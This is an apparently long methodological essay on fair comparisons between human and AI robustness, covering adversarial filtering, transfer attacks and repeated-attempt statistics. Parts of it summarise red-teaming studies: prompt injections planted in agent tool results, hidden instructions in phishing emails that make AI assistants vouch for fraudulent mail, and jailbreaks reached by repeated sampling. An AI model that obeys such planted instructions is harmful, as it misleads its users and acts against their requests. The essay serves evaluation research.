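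In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) had image networks classify every possible square region of a given size in a photo. They then looked for regions where shifting the region by one pixel, or shrinking it by two pixels in width and height, changed the answer from right to wrong or vice versa. They showed people 40 pairs of regions that differed by such a reduction, with a different group of 20 people seeing each region in a pair. People's success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence in the right answer differed by 56%.

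Srivastava and colleagues concluded that networks are much more fragile than people, but they had chosen the regions because networks failed on them. In six photos, they also found 13.4 fragile regions per photo for networks and 5.3 for people. These counts are hard to compare because the researchers could search every region with a network but not with people. Their stronger evidence is that a change of two pixels was enough to make the networks fail, while Ullman's team had cropped a piece or cut its resolution by about a fifth at each step.

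Funke and colleagues then tested BagNet-33, the network that had classified outlines from small patches, with a search much like the one Ullman's team had used with people. At each step they kept the reduced image for which the network gave the right label the highest probability, and they stopped when that probability fell below 50%. The final step lowered it by 0.99 on average. For a photo of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002.

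| Who or what selected the crops | Drop for people | Drop for machines |
|---|---|---|
| People (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Networks (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| A network (Funke and colleagues) | Not tested | 0.99 |

In each experiment that tested both, the side used to select the crops had the larger drop. The table does not show that BagNet-33 is more fragile than people. The 0.71 is an average over many people, who don't all stop recognising an object at the same point, whereas the 0.99 is based on one network's confidence, and such networks tend to be nearly certain one way or the other. The sample was also small, because BagNet-33 could recognise only three of the nine usable photos from Ullman's experiment even when shown them whole. However, Funke and colleagues also found a large drop on a bigger set of photos.

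So a sudden drop is not unique to people. But people and networks do seem to rely on different details, since their fragile regions overlapped by less than 6% in the photos Srivastava and colleagues compared.

Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*. They tested over 3,000 people to find the smallest recognisable crops of 36 kitchen videos, then gave those crops to a video model. People's accuracy fell sharply below the minimal size, while the model's fell more gradually. Selecting the crops by human performance would tend to produce this difference. Half of the videos were "hard" ones, for which another model's five best guesses had not included the right action, and choosing them probably favoured people in the overall scores.

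### Adversarial filtering

When most AI models score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them. Developers therefore often use adversarial filtering, in which they run a model on a large pool of questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. *KMMMU* (2026), a test based on Korean exam questions with images, began with 68,214 questions. Removing duplicates and every question that any of four models could answer left 3,466.

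Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined what filtering does to a comparison. They used a method called AFLite, which works in rounds:

1. Train the filter model briefly on the task, and use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random part of the training examples.
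3. Remove the examples that most of these classifiers get right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining examples until a round removes very few.

AFLite removes examples that are easy to answer using the filter model's internal representation. These are not exactly the same as the examples the model itself gets right. Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to train its classifiers without the test examples. On four sets of questions, they used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

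Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. In MNLI, one of the four sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this is expected, because when most models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. On the two commonsense sets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the order also changed between filters.

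Filtering hurt the model used as the filter more than it hurt other models. When the filter came from the same pretrained model as the one being tested, nearly all the tested models fell in the ranking and none rose. A similar pattern appeared in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model as it tried to answer them. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can push its score below chance, which ignorance alone can't do.

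*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports a related difference between two parts of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The test's developers built the first part from questions that a version of GPT-3 got wrong, then used those questions as inspiration for a second part, which they did not filter. Other GPT-3 models did much better on the second part.

Filtering for questions a model fails also raises the share of bad questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key. A model answers all 20 correctly but is marked wrong, and it makes real mistakes on 40 of the other 980. An experimenter who keeps only the model's 60 apparent failures raises the share of bad questions from 2% to a third.

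Phang and colleagues found signs of this in two datasets for which five annotators had judged each example. The stronger the filter model, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that remained after filtering. The researchers could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any case, they are a poor basis for comparing models with people. If only three of five annotators chose the official answer, we should expect people to score about 60% on that example, however carefully they read it.

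Manual checks can help identify invalid questions. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested four models on 2,200 questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. The 147 that all four missed especially needed checking, since they might be invalid as well as hard. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions automatically, and human evaluators judged only 76% of its questions valid. The best model scored 20%, and some of its failures may have been on questions that nobody could answer properly.

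### Easy for people, hard for models

Some current benchmarks select items that people find easy and models find hard. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2,876 questions about pictures as "human-easy by construction and model-hard by evaluation". One question is how many eggs three trays can hold. The researchers accepted a question only if three people independently answered it correctly. They also removed questions that models could answer without the picture and, in a final step, questions that models had already mastered.

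The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. A question counted as solved if at least one of three tries was right. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each independent try would also score about 66%, so a user who asks only once may get a right answer much less often than that.

The 34-point gap doesn't show how much better people are than the best model at seeing, because the way the questions were selected put people's score at 100% and lowered the models' scores. Selection could do this even if models were better overall. Suppose people get 90% of 10,000 questions right, a model gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. People will get about 450 questions right that the model gets wrong, and on a test made of these, people would score 100% and the model 0%. The model will get about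 950 questions right that people get wrong, and a test made of those would give the opposite result.

New participants would probably not score 100% on HumanSightBench either. If each person has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, three people will all get it right 73% of the time, so a question that one person in ten gets wrong can still pass the check.

The results do support the narrower claim that Su and colleagues make. Models still fail on many visual tasks that ordinary people can do, and these failures don't seem to come from vague questions or a lack of specialist knowledge. Someone who plans to have a model count stock from photographs should take the counting result seriously. Su and colleagues say that the failures don't define human-level perception or show why models fail.

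The claim that questions are easy for people also needs testing. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 questions designed to be trivial for people. All eight models tested got the same three questions wrong every time, but the benchmark's developers had not measured how people do on the questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compared people and models on several benchmarks meant to make models fail. People were more likely than models to answer correctly on two of them, as intended, but models did better on a third, Bamboogle.

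### Images built to divide two models

Controversial stimuli are inputs designed to make two models give different, confident answers. This selection favours neither model, and people's answers can show which model is closer to human judgement. Ordinary photographs are less useful for this, because good models mostly agree about them.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images to test four image classifiers that had already been trained to resist small adversarial changes, of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. For each image, the researchers picked two classifiers and two labels, such as "lion" and "race car". A program then adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Because the generator had learned from photographs, the images contained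 object-like shapes rather than noise.

Sixty people chose between the same two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images built against it, which is close to chance. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, so people were not guessing. The classifiers stayed near chance even on images where all ten people agreed.

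Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers compared on each image always disagreed, and people had only two options, so each answer matched exactly one classifier. The average match rate across the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, however good or bad they were.

However, the design did not force each classifier's match rate to be near 50%. If one had matched people on 87% of its images, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation. That classifier then matched the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers stood out as closer to people than the others.

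The same classifiers matched people much more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on images made using other pairs of classifiers. Seventeen further classifiers not used to make the images matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Much of the apparent gap between a classifier and people therefore came from using that classifier to build the test.

Some of the gap remained. On average, the 17 classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. These images still favour people somewhat, because they were found by searching for weaknesses in similar classifiers. Nobody searched for images that one person would judge differently from another, and Reznik and colleagues note that targeting an individual in this way would be difficult.

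### Remedies

An unfiltered sample avoids this problem because its items aren't chosen based on whether people or models fail on them. But when both get nearly every item right, the test has to be very large to produce enough failures to study.

An experimenter can include many failures and still get a fair overall score by keeping a random sample of the easy items and giving them more weight. In the first example, the experimenter could keep all 200 items that A fails and a random 100 of the 800 it passes, counting each of those 100 eight times. B would fail about 40 of the 200 and 20 of the 100. That gives the correct estimate of 40 + 8 × 20 = 200 failures in 1,000.

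Filtering by each side in turn is useful when there is no natural pool to sample from, as with attacks written for the test. If the experimenter does have a common pool, the two filtered scores also reveal which system is better overall. B's failure rate on A's failures is P(both fail) / P(A fails), and A's failure rate on B's failures is P(both fail) / P(B fails). Dividing the first by the second gives

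P(B fails) / P(A fails).

When system A failed on 200 items and system B on 300, B got 30% of A's failures wrong and A got 20% of B's failures wrong. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, which matches the ratio of their total failures. This method works even when the two systems tend to fail on the same items, but the search for failures must be equally thorough for both. The image-crop experiments don't meet this condition, because different teams used different methods for people and networks.

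Choosing test items that a third system fails on is fair only if its mistakes overlap equally with those of the two being compared. Suppose A and B are being compared, C is the filter, and each fails on 200 of 1,000 items. If C shares 120 failures with A and 40 with B, then A scores 40% and B scores 80% on the items C fails. This is a real risk when A is a model and B is a person, because C will usually be another model and may share more mistakes with A.

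Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models, which should spread the harm more evenly but would cost more and would still select ambiguous examples. Developers can also test how much the results depend on the filter. In *DRBENCHER*, 78.8% of the questions kept with one filter model also passed a second, weaker one. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety, compares 15 models from the families used for filtering with three from other families. Both checks compare only models, so they can't show whether the filter is fair to people.

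Retesting on fresh trials removes the effect of random slips. In the earlier example, A scored 44% when it retried its 200 failures, which is a better estimate of its ability on those items than 0%. That score is still far below A's 80% on the full set, because the filter also picked out the 100 items that A always fails. Retesting with people requires new participants.

New items of the same kind would be better still, but producing them may require the original filter. *Benchmark Inflation* wrote a new version of only the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA, because the GPT-3 model used to select the filtered questions was no longer available.

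## What the attacker knows and may try

In most published tests, attackers have a much easier job against models than against people. They can reset a model after each try, and they may have a copy of it and see its reply to every attack. Someone attacking people may learn only whether a person clicked, and the targets may warn their colleagues.

| | Typical test on a model | Typical test on people |
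|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label, or an action the user did not ask for | A click, a password or a payment |
| Knowledge | The model's replies, and sometimes its internal workings | The person's job and employer, and some general psychology |
| Permitted change | Often exact, such as a maximum change per pixel | Seldom stated; anything plausible and ethical |
| Attempts | Dozens to thousands per item | One or a few per person |
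| Feedback | Immediate, sometimes with the model's confidence | A click or no click, perhaps days later |
| Memory | None after a reset | Lasting, and shared with colleagues |

Few studies fill in every row, but *Decision Hijacking* (2026) comes close. It tests attacks on a system that picks an action from a list. The attacker may alter one passage in a tool's result, while the user's request, the options and their order stay the same. Three of the four attacks change the text by a fixed recipe. In the fourth, the attacker also sees the probability the system gave each option and may keep rewriting the text until it reaches a set query limit.

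The gap is probably smaller outside the laboratory. A criminal who plants instructions in a web page may never learn which agents read it, and a provider can block an account that sends thousands of odd requests. But a phisher can write to everyone in a company and may need only one of them to click.

### What each advantage is worth

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured several of these advantages separately in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 scenarios, an AI agent used tools to do a job for its user, such as booking a tutor. The attacker could add text to the last tool result, and won if the agent then made a particular unrelated tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The researchers switched off the extra defences that Google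 runs around its Gemini models, so the results describe the models alone.

The table shows how often attackers succeeded against one target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, within 150 tries.

| Attacker | Scenarios won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, able to read the target's reasoning | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, recording what worked in earlier scenarios | 95% |

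The target was the same in every row. No experimenter could give an attacker the same advantages over a human clerk, because the attacker would have to read the clerk's thoughts and erase her memory 150 times.

Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to attack. Three weaker attackers never succeeded against it within 150 tries, so an evaluator who had only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320.

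### Attacks built against someone else

Researchers often show people adversarial images built to fool a model. For the people, these are transfer attacks, meaning attacks designed for another system, so the results don't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained an image network to resist attacks and tested it on 10,000 small photos from ten categories. A standard set of four attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The network labelled 73.71% of the attacked photos correctly.

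Three people then labelled the 2,629 images that had fooled the network. They averaged about 64%, or roughly 1,675 correct answers. The researchers assumed that people would have got all of the other 7,371 right, which gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90%.

The attacks searched for changes that would fool the network, without using people's answers to guide the search, so the 90% for people and 74% for the network are not comparable measures of robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that the figures do not represent how people would perform if they were attacked themselves. An attacker who stayed within the same 8 levels but searched for the changes that most confuse people would probably fool them more often, though the study does not measure how much more often.

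The 90% figure is an upper estimate even of resistance to transfer attacks, because people would presumably have made a few mistakes on the other 7,371 images. All three people also belonged to the research team.

The study's comparison of people with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, is fairer because the attack targeted neither. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, 20 percentage points less than people did.

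If a transfer attack works on people, they must share some weakness with the model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite research by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that altered images fool people more easily when the attacked network has been trained to resist attacks. This does not show that such networks see as people do, because attacks can transfer between two systems that are only partly alike, as Reznik and colleagues point out.

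Tricks can also transfer from people to models. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment in which researchers adapted a game made for people into text for language models. Players pay to uncover hidden prizes, and some choices came with a nudge, such as a default or a suggested option. Since the game was not designed to exploit models, their poor results are more striking than they would be under an attack tuned to them. However, putting the game into text changed it, and a written suggestion may be harder to ignore than a highlighted box.

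### When the label is no longer true

Some of the images that people got "wrong" in Bartoldson and colleagues' study no longer showed what their labels said. One photo labelled "horse" had changed so much that people disagreed with the label. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on a different label, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

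Counting answers to these images as errors makes both people and models look more vulnerable than they are, and no system could score 100% except by luck. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The higher human score is partly circular, however, because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which images were valid. They were therefore bound to remove mostly images those people had got wrong. A better design would have one group judge what each altered image shows and then test a different group.

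Attacks on language models can have the same problem. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to reveal a password and keeps softening the request until the agent answers. If the final version asks only how long passwords must be, the agent has done nothing wrong by answering, so the experimenter should not count this as a successful attack.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

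1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When p is 5%, the chance is 40% after 10 attempts and 99.4% after 100. A study that allowed 100 attempts on a model and one on each person would therefore report 99.4% for the model and 5% for people, even if both were equally easy to fool on any one attempt.

The formula suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, for instance to steal a password, but some attackers need an attack that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also uses a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. The probability of this is pᵏ. If p is 80% and the attacker makes ten attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%.

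The simplest reason attempts can fail to be independent is that the target always responds to the same input in the same way. Many models generate text partly at random, but an experimenter can turn this randomness off, and then a hundred identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

Requests also differ in how easily an attack succeeds on them, and people vary in the same way. Suppose an attack has a 41% chance on one request in ten and a 1% chance on the others. The average is still 5%, but the attacker will break about 19% of requests within 10 attempts and 67% within 100, below the 40% and 99.4% that the formula gives for a uniform 5%. The correct method is to apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts at each request to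 estimate how much the rates vary, and from this predicts the result of many attempts.

Attackers may also learn from failure, which raises p as they go. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an attacker up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, and the attacker revised the attack in response to the agent. The table compares results for three of the paper's seven agents with the formula's predictions based on the first attempt.

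| Agent | First attempt | Formula, 64 attempts | Actual, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

The first-attempt figures for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 come from only five and six successes, but chance could hardly raise the predictions much above 55%. Differences between tasks can't explain why the actual figures are higher than predicted either, because they would make the actual figures lower. The revisions must have made the attacks more effective. For Sonnet 5, the actual figure is far below the prediction, probably because on many tasks no version of the attack worked. A one-attempt test would have ranked GPT-5.5 safest of the seven agents and Kimi K2 among the next safest. After up to 64 attempts, Sonnet 5 was the safest and Kimi K2 the least safe.

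Researchers have begun to adapt phishing emails to AI agents too. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) revised the emails based on each agent's responses.

Targets and defenders can also learn, which lowers p. An employee who has just spotted one forged invoice will look harder at the next. *LaCache* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that reuse stored answers, calculates that an attacker would need on the order of a hundred attempts for an even chance of getting past its defence. It adds that so many attempts would make the attacker much more visible to ordinary monitoring. The formula gives such an attacker's chance of success only if nobody intervenes first.

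Finally, repeated attempts accumulate scoring errors as well as real successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small older model from Meta. It refused all 50 when asked once. When the researchers made each request 100 times, a simple check for refusal phrases found at least one non-refusal for every request, a success rate of 100%, but some of these "successes" were gibberish. Another AI model, which judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, put the rate at 50%, and a rough manual check put it at 42%.

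Repetition alone achieved a lot by any of these measures. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the undisguised request as many times as the attack. Otherwise, a researcher may credit the disguise with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

### An attack optimised against people

Researchers cannot run a search of thousands of attempts on one person, but they can run it on a model of how people behave. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

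1. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, using data from people whom nobody was trying to manipulate.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the simulated person's choices. It could practise as often as necessary.
3. They tested the adversary on new people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would carry a reward each time, and tried to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply put more rewards on the target.

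The researchers trained the predictor on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from squares with equal rewards. The adversary began by rewarding the target until the person favoured it. It then placed rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so most of those rewards went unseen. *Attractor Inversion* later analysed choices in this task with much smaller networks and found that the adversary mainly shifted how participants responded to unrewarded choices.

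In the same task, attacks were much less effective against a learner they weren't trained on. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. It got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the simulated people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got the simulated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time and Q-learning 55.2%. Testing the simulated people only with the attack built for Q-learning would have made them seem much harder to steer than they were.

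In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. They made 11.7 errors on average when an adversary chose the order of the shapes, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a small effect, but the adversary could change only the order and got no feedback from the person it was attacking.

The last task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any amount with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and repaid nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

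These are technically transfer attacks too, because the adversary was trained on a simulated person. But the simulation was trained to copy human choices in the same task, whereas the networks in image studies were trained to label photographs. The real participants were somewhat harder to steer than the simulated ones (70% against 76.4%), so a better simulation might produce a stronger attack. The experiments also provide little evidence about fraud, because participants who picked the wrong square did not lose anything like a salary or a password.

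### Attacks that only one side can perceive

An email can contain text that an AI assistant reads but the mail program never displays. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The visible part of the email offered the recipient a password-protected attachment. Hidden text could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

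An experimenter could give this email to people and agents and truthfully report that no person obeyed the hidden instructions. That result would be almost meaningless, because no person saw the instructions. It would reflect what reached each side, not how well each judged it, as with image changes too faint for a screen to display.

To separate the two, an experimenter can test versions with the instructions hidden, visible and absent. Suppose an agent obeys 20% of hidden instructions and 19% of visible ones. Hiding the text then has little effect on the agent and mainly helps the attacker by keeping the agent's user from noticing. If the agent instead obeys only 5% of visible instructions, it may be failing to treat hidden text as a warning sign, even though honest senders rarely hide instructions. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an email reaches an AI system. Testing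 with this filter would show how safe the agent is in normal use, and repeating the test without it would show how much the agent depends on the filter.

People can perceive attacks that some models can't. An agent that receives only an email's text can't see a forged company logo, and an agent that reads a transcript can't hear the fear in a caller's voice. Leaving out all such attacks would make people look safer than they are.

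In the campaign Mascellino describes, it is unclear whose failure to count. If the assistant's summary calls a fraudulent email urgent and the user then opens the attachment, both have been fooled, but the user might have ignored the email without the summary. Separate success rates for people and agents don't measure the summary's influence on the user, so the experimenter also needs to test people who use an assistant.

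### Ways to match the attackers

An experimenter can give both attackers the same number of attempts. This is simple, but the number chosen can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on a model called Vicuna. One wrapped the request in a science-fiction story and had a single try. The other kept rewording the request and could draw on up to 25 responses. The rewording won, by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five responses, the story won, by 66% to 16%. (The rewording attack also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.)

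The same number of attempts is not equally realistic against people and agents either. Suppose staff fall for 8% of single emails and an agent obeys 4% of single injections. The attacker fools 15% of staff within three emails, but by then someone has reported the sender. Nobody reports attacks on the agent, and after 50 revised attempts the attacker has succeeded on 60% of tasks. Staff are twice as vulnerable as the agent to a single attempt, but the agent is four times as vulnerable when attackers do all they can. It is best to report success rates after one, a few and many attempts, as far as the human participants' patience allows.

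Another approach is to give both attackers the same information. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. Comparing a white-box attack on a model with a phishing test on staff has this problem, since nobody has full access to the workings of a person's brain. Attackers who see only the target's responses are easier to match.

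Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, 2025) came close to this by applying Dezfouli and colleagues' method to four language models, all now old. For each model, they trained a predictor on that model's choices and an adversary against the predictor, with the same limit of 25 rewards per option.

| Target of the attack | Chose the adversary's option |
|---|---|
| People (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 70% |
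| GPT-3.5 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% |

GPT-3.5 looks about as resistant as people, but the adversary raised the rate at which it chose the target option by 38 points, from 30% before the attack to 68%. The other three models tended to settle on one option, which made them easy to predict.

The investment game gave a different ranking. The greedy adversary earned 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, but only 205 from Gemini 1.5, which itself earned 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also finished with more than their adversaries, but they did this by investing little. They were nearly as cautious with a partner trained to share the earnings evenly, so they avoided exploitation partly by giving up gains that both sides could have made. People trusted the fair partner and did well.

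The tasks still differed. People saw squares and faces and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models read a story about finding gold on two planets, with every earlier result written out. But the attackers had similar knowledge, powers and feedback, which is rare in comparisons of people and models.

The experimenter can also use the strongest attack available against each side. This suits a company deciding whether to give a job to staff or to an agent, because real attackers will use the strongest attack they can. The company should still leave out attacks that no criminal could carry out, such as those that need a copy of a model its developer keeps private.

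The weakness of this approach is that the strongest *known* attack depends on how hard people have looked for one. Researchers can't attack an employee hundreds of times, and they can't ethically threaten her or pretend that her child is in hospital, though criminals do both. Measured vulnerability is therefore likely to fall further short of the true worst case for people than for models.

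## One model against many people

Suppose a company's staff fall for 5% of the phishing emails in a test. This could mean that everyone has a 5% chance of falling for each email, or that 5% of the staff fall for every email and the rest never do. If each person gets only one email, the results look the same. After ten independent emails, about 40% of equally vulnerable staff will have fallen for at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the same few people always fall, the figure will still be 5%, and the company could prevent most of the damage by adding checks on those people's payments. Checking only a few people's payments would do little if everyone were equally vulnerable.

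A 5% rate for an AI agent is just as ambiguous. The agent may lapse at random on one attempt in 20, or it may always obey 5% of malicious messages and never obey the others. The difference matters because many companies can run copies of the same model. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 1,000 copies. If lapses are random, about 50 copies will obey. If each message always gets the same response, all 1,000 will obey or none will. Over many messages the average is 5% in both cases, but in the second case an attacker can try messages on one copy until one works and then send that message to the rest. A phisher can also test an email on a few people, but an email that fools them won't necessarily fool everyone else.

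In practice, companies give their copies of a model different instructions and tools, so some copies may resist an attack that works on others. A shared weakness also has an advantage for defenders, because a developer can fix it in every copy, while employees have to learn one by one.

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to send each person several emails, send the model each message several times, and report the results by person and by message. Even then, testing one model doesn't show whether another model trained the same way would have the same weaknesses.

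### Counterparts of a participant

Experimenters can enlarge the machine sample in several ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Counterpart of a person | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | The random starting weights, the order of the training data, or both | Whether a result comes from the design and data or from one particular run |
| Different model | Design, training data and often the developer | Whether a result holds for models more widely |
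| Repeated sample | Random choices made while producing the answer | How consistent one model is |
| Changed prompt | Wording, instructions or an assigned character | How much a result depends on the set-up |

A new training run is probably the closest match to a new person. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested how much networks differ when only the starting weights change. They trained ten image networks of the same design on the same photos in the same order, and all ten scored between 84.4% and 85.9%.

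The researchers then compared the networks' internal activity. They gave each network 1,000 images and measured how differently each layer responded to the two images in every possible pair, which gives 499,500 distances per layer. If two networks distinguish the images in similar ways, their distances will correlate, and the square of the correlation is the share of variance they have in common. The networks were very alike in the first layer, but the shared variance fell to 44% by the last. In two other network designs, the lowest figures were 71% and 62%. The fall was about as large between networks trained on entirely different photos of the same kinds of object.

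Training rewards a network for telling cats from trucks, and the ten networks arranged the categories in much the same way. Most of their differences were in how they arranged images within a category, such as whether one cat photo was closer to a second than to a third, which the training doesn't determine.

Mehrer and colleagues advise researchers to treat networks like experimental participants and test groups of them. But how much the networks' internal activity differs depends on the measure. With another definition of distance, the shared variance in the last layer was 74% instead of 44%. In *Visual perception of liquids*, 100 networks of one design developed very similar internal activity despite different starting weights and training sequences. Differences in internal activity need not lead to different mistakes.

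Other studies did find differences in behaviour, especially on unfamiliar material. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared training runs of BERT, an early language model from Google. On most ordinary tests, two runs gave the same answer over 90% of the time, but on questions unlike the training data, accuracy varied over a range of nearly 20%. Tartaglini and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether two shapes are the same and reported the median of five runs. In one run, their best network did much worse on unfamiliar shapes, although only the order of the training images had changed. Anyone who had seen only that run might have concluded that the network couldn't learn the rule.

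In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences under attack. They took 75 small language models, three from each of 25 collections of training text, and gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order, making 150 models. They then measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got past each model's refusals.

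| What two models shared | Correlation between their results | Chance that a prompt that nearly always worked on one also did on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" here means at least nine times in ten. Retraining a model on the same text changed *which* prompts worked almost as much as training it on different text did. How *often* prompts worked depended more on the text than on the run. The researchers also repeated one run with the same starting weights and data order, but the result was only slightly closer to the original than a fresh run would have been. Tiny differences in the processors' calculations may have changed the outcome.

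The 0.984 suggests that two products can share most of their weaknesses if their developers start from the same base model. But real developers' safety training would differ more than it did in these pairs, so the overlap might be smaller.

These models had only about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and larger ones may vary less between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs of larger language models grew more alike again late in training, while runs of smaller ones never did. But they compared predictions of the next word, not responses to attacks. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs, including some outliers, for studying such variation, but their largest models have 410 million parameters. The main obstacle is the processor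 time needed, which Chang and colleagues illustrate with a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours.

Testing a different model is much cheaper, but models from different developers may have a lot in common. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that separate language models are not independent. Ten models trained on much of the same web text may give less information than ten unrelated people.

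Repeated samples are even easier to collect, and some researchers call them participants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) simulated 30 "LLM-participants" per model and condition. Each was a separate series of requests, with its own number that determined the questions and their order. The 30 therefore differed in what the researchers asked, but the same model answered every time.

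Sampling a model again may not produce a new answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of final replies that a model gave under the same conditions. With default settings, 23.3% of the pairs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exactly the same text. The figure was 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and under 0.7% for every other model.

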